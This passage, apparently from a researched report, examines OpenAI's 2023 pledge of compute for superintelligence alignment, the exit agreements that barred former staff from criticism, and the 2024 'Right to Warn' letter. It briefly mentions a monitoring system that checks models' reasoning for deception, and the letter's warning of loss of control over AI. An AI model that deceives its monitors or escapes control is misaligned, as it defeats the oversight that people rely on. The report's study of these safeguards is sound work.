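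Both sides may be right about different kinds of work. Integration suits research that improves the next model, because the people building that model will want the results. It works much less well for research on systems that do not exist yet, which is what the Superalignment team did. That research competes with the next release for people and chips, and it will not have results by the launch date.

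Oversight was also a problem. The Information pointed out that the new structure seemed to give Altman more direct control. OpenAI had just created a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board, but the committee included Altman and three other directors, who together made up half the board. Altman left the committee that September. Dissolving the Superalignment team also removed the only group that could tell whether the team was getting the fifth of OpenAI's compute it had been promised.

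## The promise of 20 percent of computing power

OpenAI's pledge of compute for superintelligence research is the easiest of its safety promises to test with arithmetic, because it includes a number and a time period. Critics usually say that OpenAI broke the pledge, while OpenAI says that it is keeping it. The answer depends largely on how one reads a single sentence, so this section covers the wording before the evidence.

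### The wording

Leike and Sutskever's *Introducing Superalignment*, which OpenAI published on 5 July 2023, contains two versions of the pledge. At the top, they announced a new team and said that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date "to this effort". Further down, they promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.

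OpenAI promised 20 percent but gave no unit for "compute". One could count chips, hours of use or calculations performed, and the choice matters because new chips perform far more calculations per hour than old ones.

OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power "we've secured to date", meaning as of July 2023, so the amount would not grow with the company. Leike told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that summer that the phrase covered everything OpenAI could already use plus everything it had ordered. OpenAI did not publish either quantity.

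The phrase "over the next four years" sets an end date for using the compute, but not a pace. Leike told Filan (2023) in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* that the end date was mid-2027. The phrase is also ambiguous about what happens over the four years. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating a fifth of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which applies the period to the supply of chips, but OpenAI probably meant the period for using them.

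Finally, OpenAI promised the compute for solving a problem rather than to a particular team. It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. When Wiblin suggested that Leike's staff might have the most compute per person of anyone, Leike replied that the compute was for solving the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, he said, his team might develop a method, and another team that was good at running things at scale might then use much of the compute on it.

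Hardly anyone kept these qualifications in mind, even the people who knew them best. Leike posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Wiblin told his listeners that the project would get over 20 percent of OpenAI's computational resources. In the interview he did raise a concern, which he attributed to others, that a fifth of the compute secured so far might end up small compared with what OpenAI would have later. Leike answered that the right comparison was with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, and that this spending would rise by much more than a factor of three. He took the pledge as a sign that the company was serious, since nobody had forced it to make one.

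### What the team received

Fortune published the first detailed account on 21 May 2024, days after the team was disbanded. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or equity. They all said that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023.

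OpenAI revised its compute budget every quarter, and it gave the team far less than the pledge implied. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects, but the leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati, then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor the company responded to Kahn. The team still published some work, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

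The same source said that OpenAI never settled how to calculate the 20 percent. Nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three and most of it in the fourth.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's problems getting compute began. Five said that access got worse after the board tried to fire Altman in November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work after that, and nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said that the problems had been there from the start. Both accounts could be true, since the team could have been short of chips from the start and then lost its best advocate. But if the problems began only in November, OpenAI may have meant the pledge and let it lapse after a political fight, whereas if they began in July, OpenAI probably never had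 a plan to deliver.

The *New Yorker*'s April 2026 investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, supports the second possibility. Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes its passage on the pledge in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its resources at 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips", a detail Tech Brew also highlighted. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the magazine that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

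Some of Kahn's half dozen sources may well be among the *New Yorker*'s four, since the team had only about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it. The two counts therefore can't simply be added to make ten witnesses. Many of the team's members also had reason to resent how things ended. However, OpenAI must have records of who used its chips, and it could refute a figure of 1 or 2 percent by publishing a better one. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it reserved the better hardware for profitable work, but it offers no percentage of its own.

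### How large was the shortfall?

Suppose that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. About ten months then passed before OpenAI disbanded the team. The three schedules that Kahn's source described would have required very different amounts by that point:

| Reading of the pledge | Due after ten months | Due over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent each year | 16.7 units | 80 units |
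| 5 percent each year | 4.2 units | 20 units |
| 1 percent a year for three years, the rest in the fourth | 0.8 units | 20 or 80 units |

The *New Yorker*'s figure can't be compared directly with these because it is a share of the company's compute, presumably everything OpenAI was running at the time, while the pledge is a share of the July 2023 stock. If OpenAI's compute had stayed flat, 1 to 2 percent of it over ten months would be 0.8 to 1.7 units. If it was growing fast enough to triple in a year, OpenAI would have had about 136 units over those ten months, and the team would have received 1.4 to 2.7 of them.

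Even the highest of these numbers is only about a sixth of what the first reading required and two thirds of what the second required. For 2 percent to satisfy the second reading, OpenAI's compute would have had to average two and a half times its July 2023 level over the whole period. To satisfy the first, it would have had to average ten times that level, which is not credible.

If the pledge allowed most of the computing power to come in later years, though, OpenAI was roughly on schedule. The reported allocation is almost exactly the 1 or 2 percent that Kahn's source gave as an example of how little the pledge might require early on.

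These rough figures assume that the team's share held steady for ten months and that all 100 units were available from the first day. Some of the compute OpenAI had "secured" was still on order, so the true requirement in the first months was probably somewhat lower. The old chips may widen the gap, if the *New Yorker*'s sources had not already allowed for their quality. These uncertainties would not close the large gap on the first reading, but they make the comparison with the second less certain.

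### A fifth of a growing company

The people whose doubt Wiblin passed on to Leike were right about the growth in computing capacity. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), gives the company's capacity by the electric power it draws: 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. By her figures, capacity roughly tripled each year.

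In the example, a fifth of the 2023 stock is 20 units a year. If the total triples annually, it reaches 300 units after one year and 900 after two, so the share represented by those 20 units falls to 6.7 percent and then 2.2 percent. The real decline was probably steeper. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI points out that newer chips do more work with the same electrical power, and estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, the share would fall from 20 percent to 5 percent after one year and just over 1 percent after two.

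Anyone who took the announcement to mean that a fifth of OpenAI's resources would go to alignment for four years expected far more than the company had promised. OpenAI could easily have corrected this impression but had little reason to.

Growth also makes the promise easier to keep late. If capacity had kept tripling, it would have reached 2,700 units a year by July 2026, and OpenAI could then deliver all 80 units of the strictest reading in the final year with less than 3 percent of its compute. The pledge was hardest to keep at the beginning, when the promised fifth was a fifth of nearly all the compute the company had and ChatGPT's users also needed chips. This may explain the refusals better than hostility to safety research does. It would also make Murati's reported remark easier to understand, since what looked unrealistic in early 2024 would have been manageable two years later.

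### Did OpenAI break the promise?

OpenAI's best defence is that about 38 of the 48 months remained when it disbanded the team. If the company never agreed to any milestones, nobody can show that it had missed a four-year target after ten months.

The research plan gives some reason to spend the compute late. The team's goal was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as capable as a human expert, and then run many copies of it. Leike told Wiblin that none of the existing methods was ready to run at scale. Most of the compute would be useful only once the automated researcher existed, so a sensible manager might well have given the team little in the first year and a lot in the fourth.

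This defence would be stronger if OpenAI had had a plan to save the compute for later. Kahn's source said that OpenAI never gave the team a schedule of any kind, and a company with such a plan can normally say when it will provide the compute. The team also kept asking for compute for current work, and its early experiments had to succeed before there would be anything to scale up. Leike had told Wiblin in 2023 that with a good plan he could make a strong case for going beyond the 20 percent, but within a year he was failing to get a small part of that 20 percent.

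Delay also does harm. Leike wanted to solve the problem before anyone built the systems that would pose it, ideally far in advance. Some of the work needs more compute as models grow. One method he described to Wiblin would automatically examine every part of the largest model, so a fixed amount of compute would cover a smaller share as the largest model gets bigger. Researchers elsewhere cannot easily fill the gap. OpenAI argues that companies like it are in a unique position to do alignment research that depends on frontier models and significant compute.

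If Murati did say that the commitment had never been realistic, OpenAI can hardly defend itself by pointing out that the deadline had not passed. In contract law, a party that makes clear before the deadline that it will not perform commits an anticipatory breach. The pledge was not a contract, but the same reasoning seems fair. However, the remark is second-hand, and she may have been talking about that year's budget.

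OpenAI's other defence is that people outside the Superalignment team could do the work. The announcement supports this, and so does Leike's own 2023 explanation. Kahn goes too far in describing the pledge as a commitment to give the team 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power.

The work still had to be about superintelligence, though. In the announcement, OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and disinformation. Leike made the same distinction when he told Wiblin that preventing abuse was part of the work on the ChatGPT product, while his own project was for "alignment problems that we don't really have yet". The defence works only if another group at OpenAI was using large amounts of compute on those future problems while the company's head of alignment complained that he could not get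 any. That is possible but unlikely. By August 2024, the departures Kokotajlo described to Goldman had also left fewer people to use the compute.

OpenAI did not clearly break its promise, because on the most lenient reading it had until 2027 to provide the computing power. But it used the 20 percent figure to recruit and keep researchers, gave them a small fraction of that amount, set no schedule for the rest, and then disbanded the team that was supposed to be the main user. Researchers who joined because of the announcement had good reason to feel misled, even if its wording was legally defensible.

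### The senators' question

Five members of the US Senate (2024), led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman on 22 July. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was.

The senators cited both the original announcement and Kahn's article, but their question did not match the pledge. They left out "secured to date", which turned a fixed amount into a share of all the computing power OpenAI would ever have and made the promise harder to keep. They also replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety, a much wider field, which made the promise easier to keep.

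Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded for the company, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to US lawmakers’ concerns*. OpenAI wrote that it had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety over a multi-year period. It said the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that it was still upholding it. Altman wrote on X on 1 August that "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20 percent of the computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

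| Statement | Share | Of what | Period | For what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20 percent | Compute secured to date | Four years | Superintelligence alignment |
| Senators, July 2024 | 20 percent | OpenAI's computing resources | None | Research on AI safety |
| OpenAI's reply | At least 20 percent | Compute it had secured | Several years | Safety across the company |
| Altman, August 2024 | At least 20 percent | "The computing resources" | None | Safety across the company |

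Altman presented this as a restatement, and it partly was, since OpenAI had said in 2023 that many teams would contribute. But "safety efforts" is a new and far looser purpose. It could cover the filters that stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice, or the tests OpenAI runs before each release, which the original announcement had treated as separate work. OpenAI was already doing such work before July 2023, so it could perhaps meet the reworded promise by relabelling that work, without devoting more computing power to the problem the pledge was about.

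Read literally, Altman's post also promises more than the original commitment, because he dropped the limit to compute already secured. On Friar's figures, a fifth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would be 0.38 gigawatts, nearly twice its total capacity two years earlier. A fifth of the 2023 capacity would be 0.04 gigawatts. Altman probably did not mean to multiply the commitment by nine or ten, and the company's formal reply kept the original limit. But readers naturally took the broader meaning. Digital Watch reported that OpenAI had pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research, without mentioning 2023.

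OpenAI did not tell the senators how much compute it had used so far when it answered their question about the pledge. They had asked for a percentage only if the company did not plan to honour the commitment, so OpenAI could avoid giving one by saying it was honouring the pledge.

### Later accounts

OpenAI does not appear to have published any accounting of the pledged computing power since. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), its progress report for the AI summit in Paris that February, describes the company's safety teams, outside testing, security and research grants, but does not mention the 20 percent. The omission is weak evidence because the report mainly concerned commitments from two earlier international summits, though it also covered other topics, including a hackathon on clean energy and a telephone number for ChatGPT.

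The 20 percent figure came up again in August 2026, in a different sense. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that a new system for monitoring the company's most capable models needs additional compute equal to roughly 20 percent of "the inference compute being monitored", meaning the compute those models use as they run. As The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted, OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute it monitors. If it monitored a tenth, the system would add 2 percent to the total.

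The monitoring would certainly count towards the pledge in Altman's version, but it is less clear whether it counts towards the original. OpenAI runs it as a safeguard, not as research, but a system that looks for deception in a model's reasoning is close to what the Superalignment team hoped to build. The monitoring suggests that OpenAI can find large amounts of compute for safety when it considers the danger immediate.

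To settle the argument, OpenAI would have to publish how much compute it had secured in July 2023, how much it has since used for superintelligence alignment, and how it decided what counts. The first figure is years old and is unlikely to still be a valuable secret. The four years covered by the promise end in July 2027.

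## The exit agreements that forbade criticism

The people who told Kahn about the Superalignment team's missing compute stayed anonymous, partly because they feared losing their equity in OpenAI. They had good reason to fear this, because until May 2024 OpenAI warned departing employees that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed exit documents that included a promise never to criticise the company.

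### How the agreements worked

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, obtained hundreds of pages of OpenAI's exit paperwork and the company documents behind it. Some of the terms look fairly ordinary on their own, but the way OpenAI combined them gave them their force.

Like many start-ups, OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity. Employees usually assume that once equity has vested on the schedule in their contract, it is as securely theirs as salary they have already received. OpenAI was valued at about $80 billion that spring, so an early employee's vested equity could be worth millions of dollars.

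The equity came through a separate holding company, and that company's incorporation documents allowed OpenAI to cancel it. Former employees would lose their vested equity unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A general release ordinarily means a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job. Someone joining OpenAI might have noticed this condition and thought little of it, since most people do not expect to sue their employer. Another clause allowed OpenAI, at its "sole and absolute discretion", to reduce a fired employee's vested equity to zero.

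The release that OpenAI actually sent to departing employees went much further. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's first report, in which she wrote that the release forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. According to Christian, in *OpenAI Employees Forced to Sign NDA Preventing Them From Ever Criticizing Company*, even people who signed could lose all their vested equity if they later broke these terms.

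OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, although the incorporation documents allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week, a representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Most people signed. Jacob Hilton, who had left OpenAI in 2023, wrote in a post reproduced by Fortune that he signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity".

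Because the agreements were secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content or contractually barred from criticizing OpenAI. Former employees also could not warn current ones about what the company would ask them to sign when they left.

### Control over share sales

OpenAI could also put pressure on people who would not sign because it decided who could take part in its tender offers, occasional sales in which a company lets chosen investors buy equity from employees. OpenAI was private, so its staff could normally turn their equity into cash only at these sales. It had held three by early 2024.

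One former employee refused to sign the first documents and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then dropped its warning that it could cancel his equity and wrote in new paperwork that if he didn't sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". As Piper points out, OpenAI could carry out this threat and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He would have owned equity worth millions of dollars on paper, with no way to turn it into cash unless OpenAI went public or was acquired.

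Former employees who did sign also had weaker rights than current staff. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) describes at least two tender offers in which former employees could sell at most $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Former employees usually had to wait months longer, and OpenAI put those who had joined competitors in a third group, outside the official offer. The terms of Aestas, a company OpenAI had set up to manage the sales, also allowed a former employee to be bought out at any time for "Fair Market Value". This alarmed people who had reported a fair market value of $0 to the tax authority each time they received equity.

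OpenAI told CNBC that it had never cancelled vested equity or forced anyone to sell for nothing, and that all eligible former employees had been able to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed. It also gave a sensible reason for treating competitors' staff separately, that the law requires sellers in a tender offer to be given confidential financial information. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, thought that OpenAI was playing hardball but that many private companies keep similar discretion over share sales. It was less usual to make a person's access to a sale depend on a document that forbade criticism.

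OpenAI gave up most of these powers in June. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reports that the company gave current and former employees the same sales limit, let competitors' staff take part in the official offers and promised not to force buyouts. Current employees kept priority whenever people wanted to sell more than investors would buy. According to Fortune (2024), the rules had changed enough by the late 2024 sale that Dario Amodei and other Anthropic executives could potentially sell any OpenAI shares they still owned. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reports that a planned sale of about $6 billion the following summer also included former employees.

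### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo refused to sign when he resigned in April 2024. He told the New York Times, in an article that the NZ Herald republished, that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million. TIME's profile of him puts it at about $2 million. The equity was hard to value, but he estimated it made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. If that share and the lower figure are both right, losing the equity would have left the family with about $300,000 at most.

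He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he could criticise OpenAI but not reveal its secrets. He said at the time that he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say. He was giving up the money to keep the option of speaking later. Few people did the same, probably because the cost was immediate and very large, and someone who planned only to find another job would have got little in return.

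Some reports say that Kokotajlo lost the equity. He expected to, but OpenAI later promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It made that promise before his 60 days were up, since a 60-day period starting in April ends on 31 May or later. His case is therefore not evidence of whether OpenAI would have carried out the threat.

### Six days in May

Piper's first report appeared on Friday 17 May, the same day as Leike's thread. OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. According to Christian, when Vox asked whether this was a change of policy, the company said only that its statement "reflects reality". OpenAI did not address the fact that it had told people it might cancel their equity.

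Altman apologised the next day. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back equity and wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He accepted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, which he said should never have been there. He called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai" and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said the company had already been correcting the paperwork for about a month, and that former employees worried about an old agreement could contact him.

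This was a fairly weak remedy, because each person had to approach the chief executive about a contract they were not supposed to mention. On 22 May, Piper published her second report, with documents bearing the signatures of Altman and other executives. That evening OpenAI said that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from the ones they had signed, except where OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the employee. A spokesperson said that the old language "doesn't reflect our values or the company we want to be".

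OpenAI sent the memo to former employees on Thursday 23 May. It wrote that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the recipient had signed. It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms or the terms against recruiting former colleagues. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees.

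It was hard to check how many people OpenAI had released from their non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) noted that few had publicly confirmed their release, and suggested that OpenAI had not written to everyone. Because the old agreement was secret, silence could mean that a person was still bound or that they did not want to discuss it. The paper proposed a public list where former employees could declare themselves free, so that readers could draw inferences from the missing names. In August, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Washington Post, whose article the Press Herald (2024) carried, that the company had voided the provisions "for all current and former employees" in May. This is broader than the May statement, which had excluded mutual agreements. OpenAI may have released the remaining people in the meantime, or the spokesperson may have been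 speaking imprecisely.

### Who knew?

The leaked documents answer some of the questions about who was responsible. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, its vice president of people, signed a separation letter telling a departing employee that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep vested equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the secret non-disparagement agreement. All three signatures on the final page of the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, were Altman's.

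It is hard to believe that Kwon did not know about the threat, because the letter he signed states it in one plain sentence. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, he wrote that the provision dated from 2019, that "the team did catch this ~month ago", and that he was to blame for its lasting so long. "Catch" is an odd word for a sentence in his own letter, although he may have meant that nobody had thought about its consequences until then. His account is also hard to reconcile with emails from that spring in which staff were still warning people about their equity. Without exact dates, one can't tell whether they sent those warnings after the executives had noticed the problem.

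The case against Altman is weaker. His signature shows that he had every opportunity to learn what the holding company could do, but chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers without reading them closely. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without his knowledge, and the company did not directly answer. His apology is also vague about what he had not known, since "this" could refer to the clause itself or to the way his staff were using it. The documents do not settle whether he had read them and apologized falsely, or had not read them and was careless about a power over nearly everything his employees had earned.

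When a former employee with a lawyer challenged the first version of the threat, somebody at OpenAI replaced it with a different threat that was easier to defend. Vox could not establish who had authorised this, but the change was deliberate, so the threat was not just forgotten boilerplate.

Many employees did not find the apologies reassuring. In June, one who had just resigned wrote in a company-wide Slack channel that leadership's responses had "completely broken" his trust. He tagged Altman, who often spoke of OpenAI's responsibility to develop AGI safely and share its benefits, and asked how Altman expected "to be trusted with that responsibility" after failing at the much simpler task of not threatening people who leave.

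### Would a court have enforced them?

No court appears to have ruled on the agreements, and there are good reasons to doubt that one would have upheld them. A contract generally requires each side to give something in exchange, called consideration, and a promise to hand over what one already owes normally does not count. In return for lifetime silence, OpenAI offered to let people keep equity that was already theirs. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

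Under OpenAI's incorporation documents, employees kept their equity only if they signed a general release. OpenAI could therefore have replied that it was giving them something by letting them keep it. But people commonly understand a release, which is what employees had agreed to sign, to mean giving up legal claims. It does not normally include a promise never to criticise anyone. The reply would be much stronger if the documents had defined "general release" to include such a promise.

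OpenAI might also have strengthened its legal position by making a modest payment or promising not to criticise the employee, because courts seldom ask whether an exchange is fair, only whether there was one. The May announcement released people from their agreements except where the agreements were mutual, and those are the ones a court would be most likely to enforce. An innocent explanation is that a mutual agreement also protects the employee, so OpenAI should not cancel it alone. The exception probably affected only a few people, perhaps mainly the group that left to found Anthropic.

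For most people, the size of the risk mattered more than the legal position. Suppose someone with $1.7 million of equity thought there was only a one-in-five chance that a court would side with OpenAI. Refusing to sign would still mean an expected loss of $340,000, plus lawyer's fees, and they would have had a week to decide. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* observed that the threat may have silenced people even though OpenAI never took anyone's equity.

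### The complaint to the SEC

The agreements may also have broken federal law. On 1 July 2024, a lawyer for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The letter followed a formal complaint to the agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four alleged violations:

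- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed OpenAI's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential even though the agreements themselves contained violations.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress created for people who report wrongdoing.

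The main legal basis was SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone, including private companies, to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. The rule covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement as well as enforcement itself, so OpenAI's usual defence that it had never cancelled any equity would not have helped it much. The changes it made in May might not have ended the matter either, because the whistleblowers wanted the SEC to fine companies even for agreements they had since corrected. Shah of Reuters quotes their request for an investigation into OpenAI's "prior NDAs".

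These allegations came from one side's lawyer, and OpenAI disputed the overall account, saying its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. The complaint's reach was also limited, because the SEC protects people who report offences against investors. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous has nothing to report to the SEC unless the company has also misled investors about the danger.

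Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa who had campaigned against such agreements for over a decade, wrote to Altman on 1 August (Grassley 2024). He asked for copies of the revised agreements, the number of requests from employees to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations since 2023. He wanted answers by 15 August. His staff had already asked for records twice in July, and his spokesperson told the Post that OpenAI had not provided them. Altman replied on X that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity, and that it had never used that right.

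No SEC action against OpenAI over the agreements appears to have become public. The agency investigates in private and does not have to explain why it drops a case, so the absence of public action is little evidence of whether the complaint had merit. In a written policy on raising concerns, OpenAI asks staff to report good-faith worries about AI safety that discussion with colleagues has not resolved. The policy covers reports made inside the company, which the exit agreements had never forbidden.

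### Anthropic's clauses

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses, though in a milder form. Around the end of June 2024, an outside critic said publicly that the company had asked at least one employee to sign a non-disparagement agreement and keep it secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in July that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had been removing them since 1 June, about a week after OpenAI's memo, because it had concluded that using them routinely conflicted with its mission.

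McCandlish said that anyone who had signed was free to disclose it, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns. This was narrower than OpenAI's release because it left open whether Anthropic would enforce them over other criticism. McCandlish added that the company would continue to honour its other obligations, such as those under mutual agreements. Anthropic released at least one person completely.

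He also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. A former employee who left in 2022 contradicted this, saying his own agreement had explicitly prohibited him from discussing its existence or terms, though he did not think Anthropic had behaved especially badly. It is not clear how many people signed. Another former employee, who left in 2023, said Anthropic never offered him such an agreement.

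| | Ordinary severance agreement | OpenAI until May 2024 | Anthropic until mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the leaver received for signing | Extra pay, often some weeks or months of salary | Equity already earned | Severance |
| What the leaver lost by refusing | The extra pay | Potentially all vested equity, or the chance to sell it | The severance |
| Could the leaver reveal the agreement? | Often not | No | Not in at least one case |

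A person who turned down Anthropic's terms would have been no poorer than before the offer, a large difference that makes the comparison with OpenAI rather unfair to Anthropic. However, the secrecy misled outsiders in the same way at both companies. Anthropic also said nothing publicly while OpenAI was being criticized for its agreements in May, and explained its own only after someone else raised the subject.

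### Secrecy and a duty to humanity

Confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses both have an ordinary business case. Companies have trade secrets, and an AI company has more reason than most to protect them, since a leaked model or security flaw could do harm. A safety researcher might well support strict confidentiality for that reason. Non-disparagement clauses have a more modest justification. *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* (Shen, 2024) opposes them but notes that they have been standard in separation agreements for years. Employers like them because a dismissed employee can tell a one-sided story that the company cannot correct without revealing private information or inviting a lawsuit. The company offers some money in exchange for signing, the employee can accept or refuse, and both sides move on.

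This justification does not fit what OpenAI did. The company applied the agreement both to people it had fired and to people who had resigned on good terms, and offered them no new money. More importantly, a non-disparagement clause covers opinions as well as secrets. Adler's complaint about the Preparedness Framework, for example, revealed no secrets, but under the old agreement he could have lost his equity for it.

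The agreements also conflicted with the fiduciary duty to humanity that OpenAI declared in its Charter. If a trustee paid the people best placed to notice mismanagement to keep quiet about it, the beneficiaries would have strong grounds to object. Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike, published on the day of Altman's apology, praised learning from feedback, but OpenAI had forbidden its best-informed critics to give any in public.

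Letting OpenAI forbid criticism by former staff would leave the company to judge whether that criticism deserved a hearing, which a fiduciary duty is meant to prevent. A defender could answer that the agreements left people free to object inside the company, and that public attacks by former staff might do humanity more harm than good if they were mistaken or helped a less careful rival. This defense has some force against any particular accusation, but it does not resolve the conflict of interest. The former employees who wrote the "right to warn" letter in June demanded, among other things, an end to such agreements.

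Neither company really tried to defend the practice on principle. OpenAI said the language did not reflect its values, and Anthropic said the clauses conflicted with its mission, so both accepted the critics' standard. OpenAI issued the release memo six days after the first report, much faster than it has responded to questions about its compute. One reason was that the critics had the documents, and nobody could dispute what the 60-day clause meant. Current employees also had money at stake, since they would all leave one day. And meeting the critics' demands required little of OpenAI, which by its own account had never used the power it was giving up.

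## The right to warn letter and the whistleblower laws that followed

After OpenAI's memo of 23 May 2024, most former employees could criticize the company, but their confidentiality agreements still stopped them from publishing the evidence. On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking companies to let staff tell outsiders about risks. Companies have since written new policies on raising concerns. Legal protections for whistleblowers took effect in California and the European Union in 2026, and a federal bill is before the US Congress.

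### The signatories and their argument

| Employer | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, former staff | Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler | 2 |
| OpenAI, current staff | None | 4 |
| Google DeepMind, former staff | Ramana Kumar | None |
| Google DeepMind, current staff | Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked at Anthropic | None |

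All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. This fits the signatories' statement that some of them feared retaliation, although people may also stay anonymous to avoid awkwardness with colleagues. Nobody then employed at Anthropic signed by name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Bengio and Hinton shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Russell co-wrote a standard AI textbook.

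The signatories' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI could bring great benefits, but it also carries serious risks.
2. Scientists, policymakers and the public could help to reduce those risks, but the companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and special forms of corporate governance do not change this.
3. The companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. They have only weak duties to share it with governments, and none to share it with anyone else.
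4. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.
5. Confidentiality agreements stop employees from voicing their concerns to anyone but the company, and whistleblower laws do not help much because they focus on illegal activity.
6. The companies should therefore commit themselves to letting employees speak.

The signatories first relied on the companies' own words, which made it hard for the companies to call their staff alarmist for repeating them. They listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI "potentially resulting in human extinction", and wrote that AI companies had acknowledged these risks, citing statements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the notes. OpenAI, for example, had written in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that AGI would come with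 "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption".

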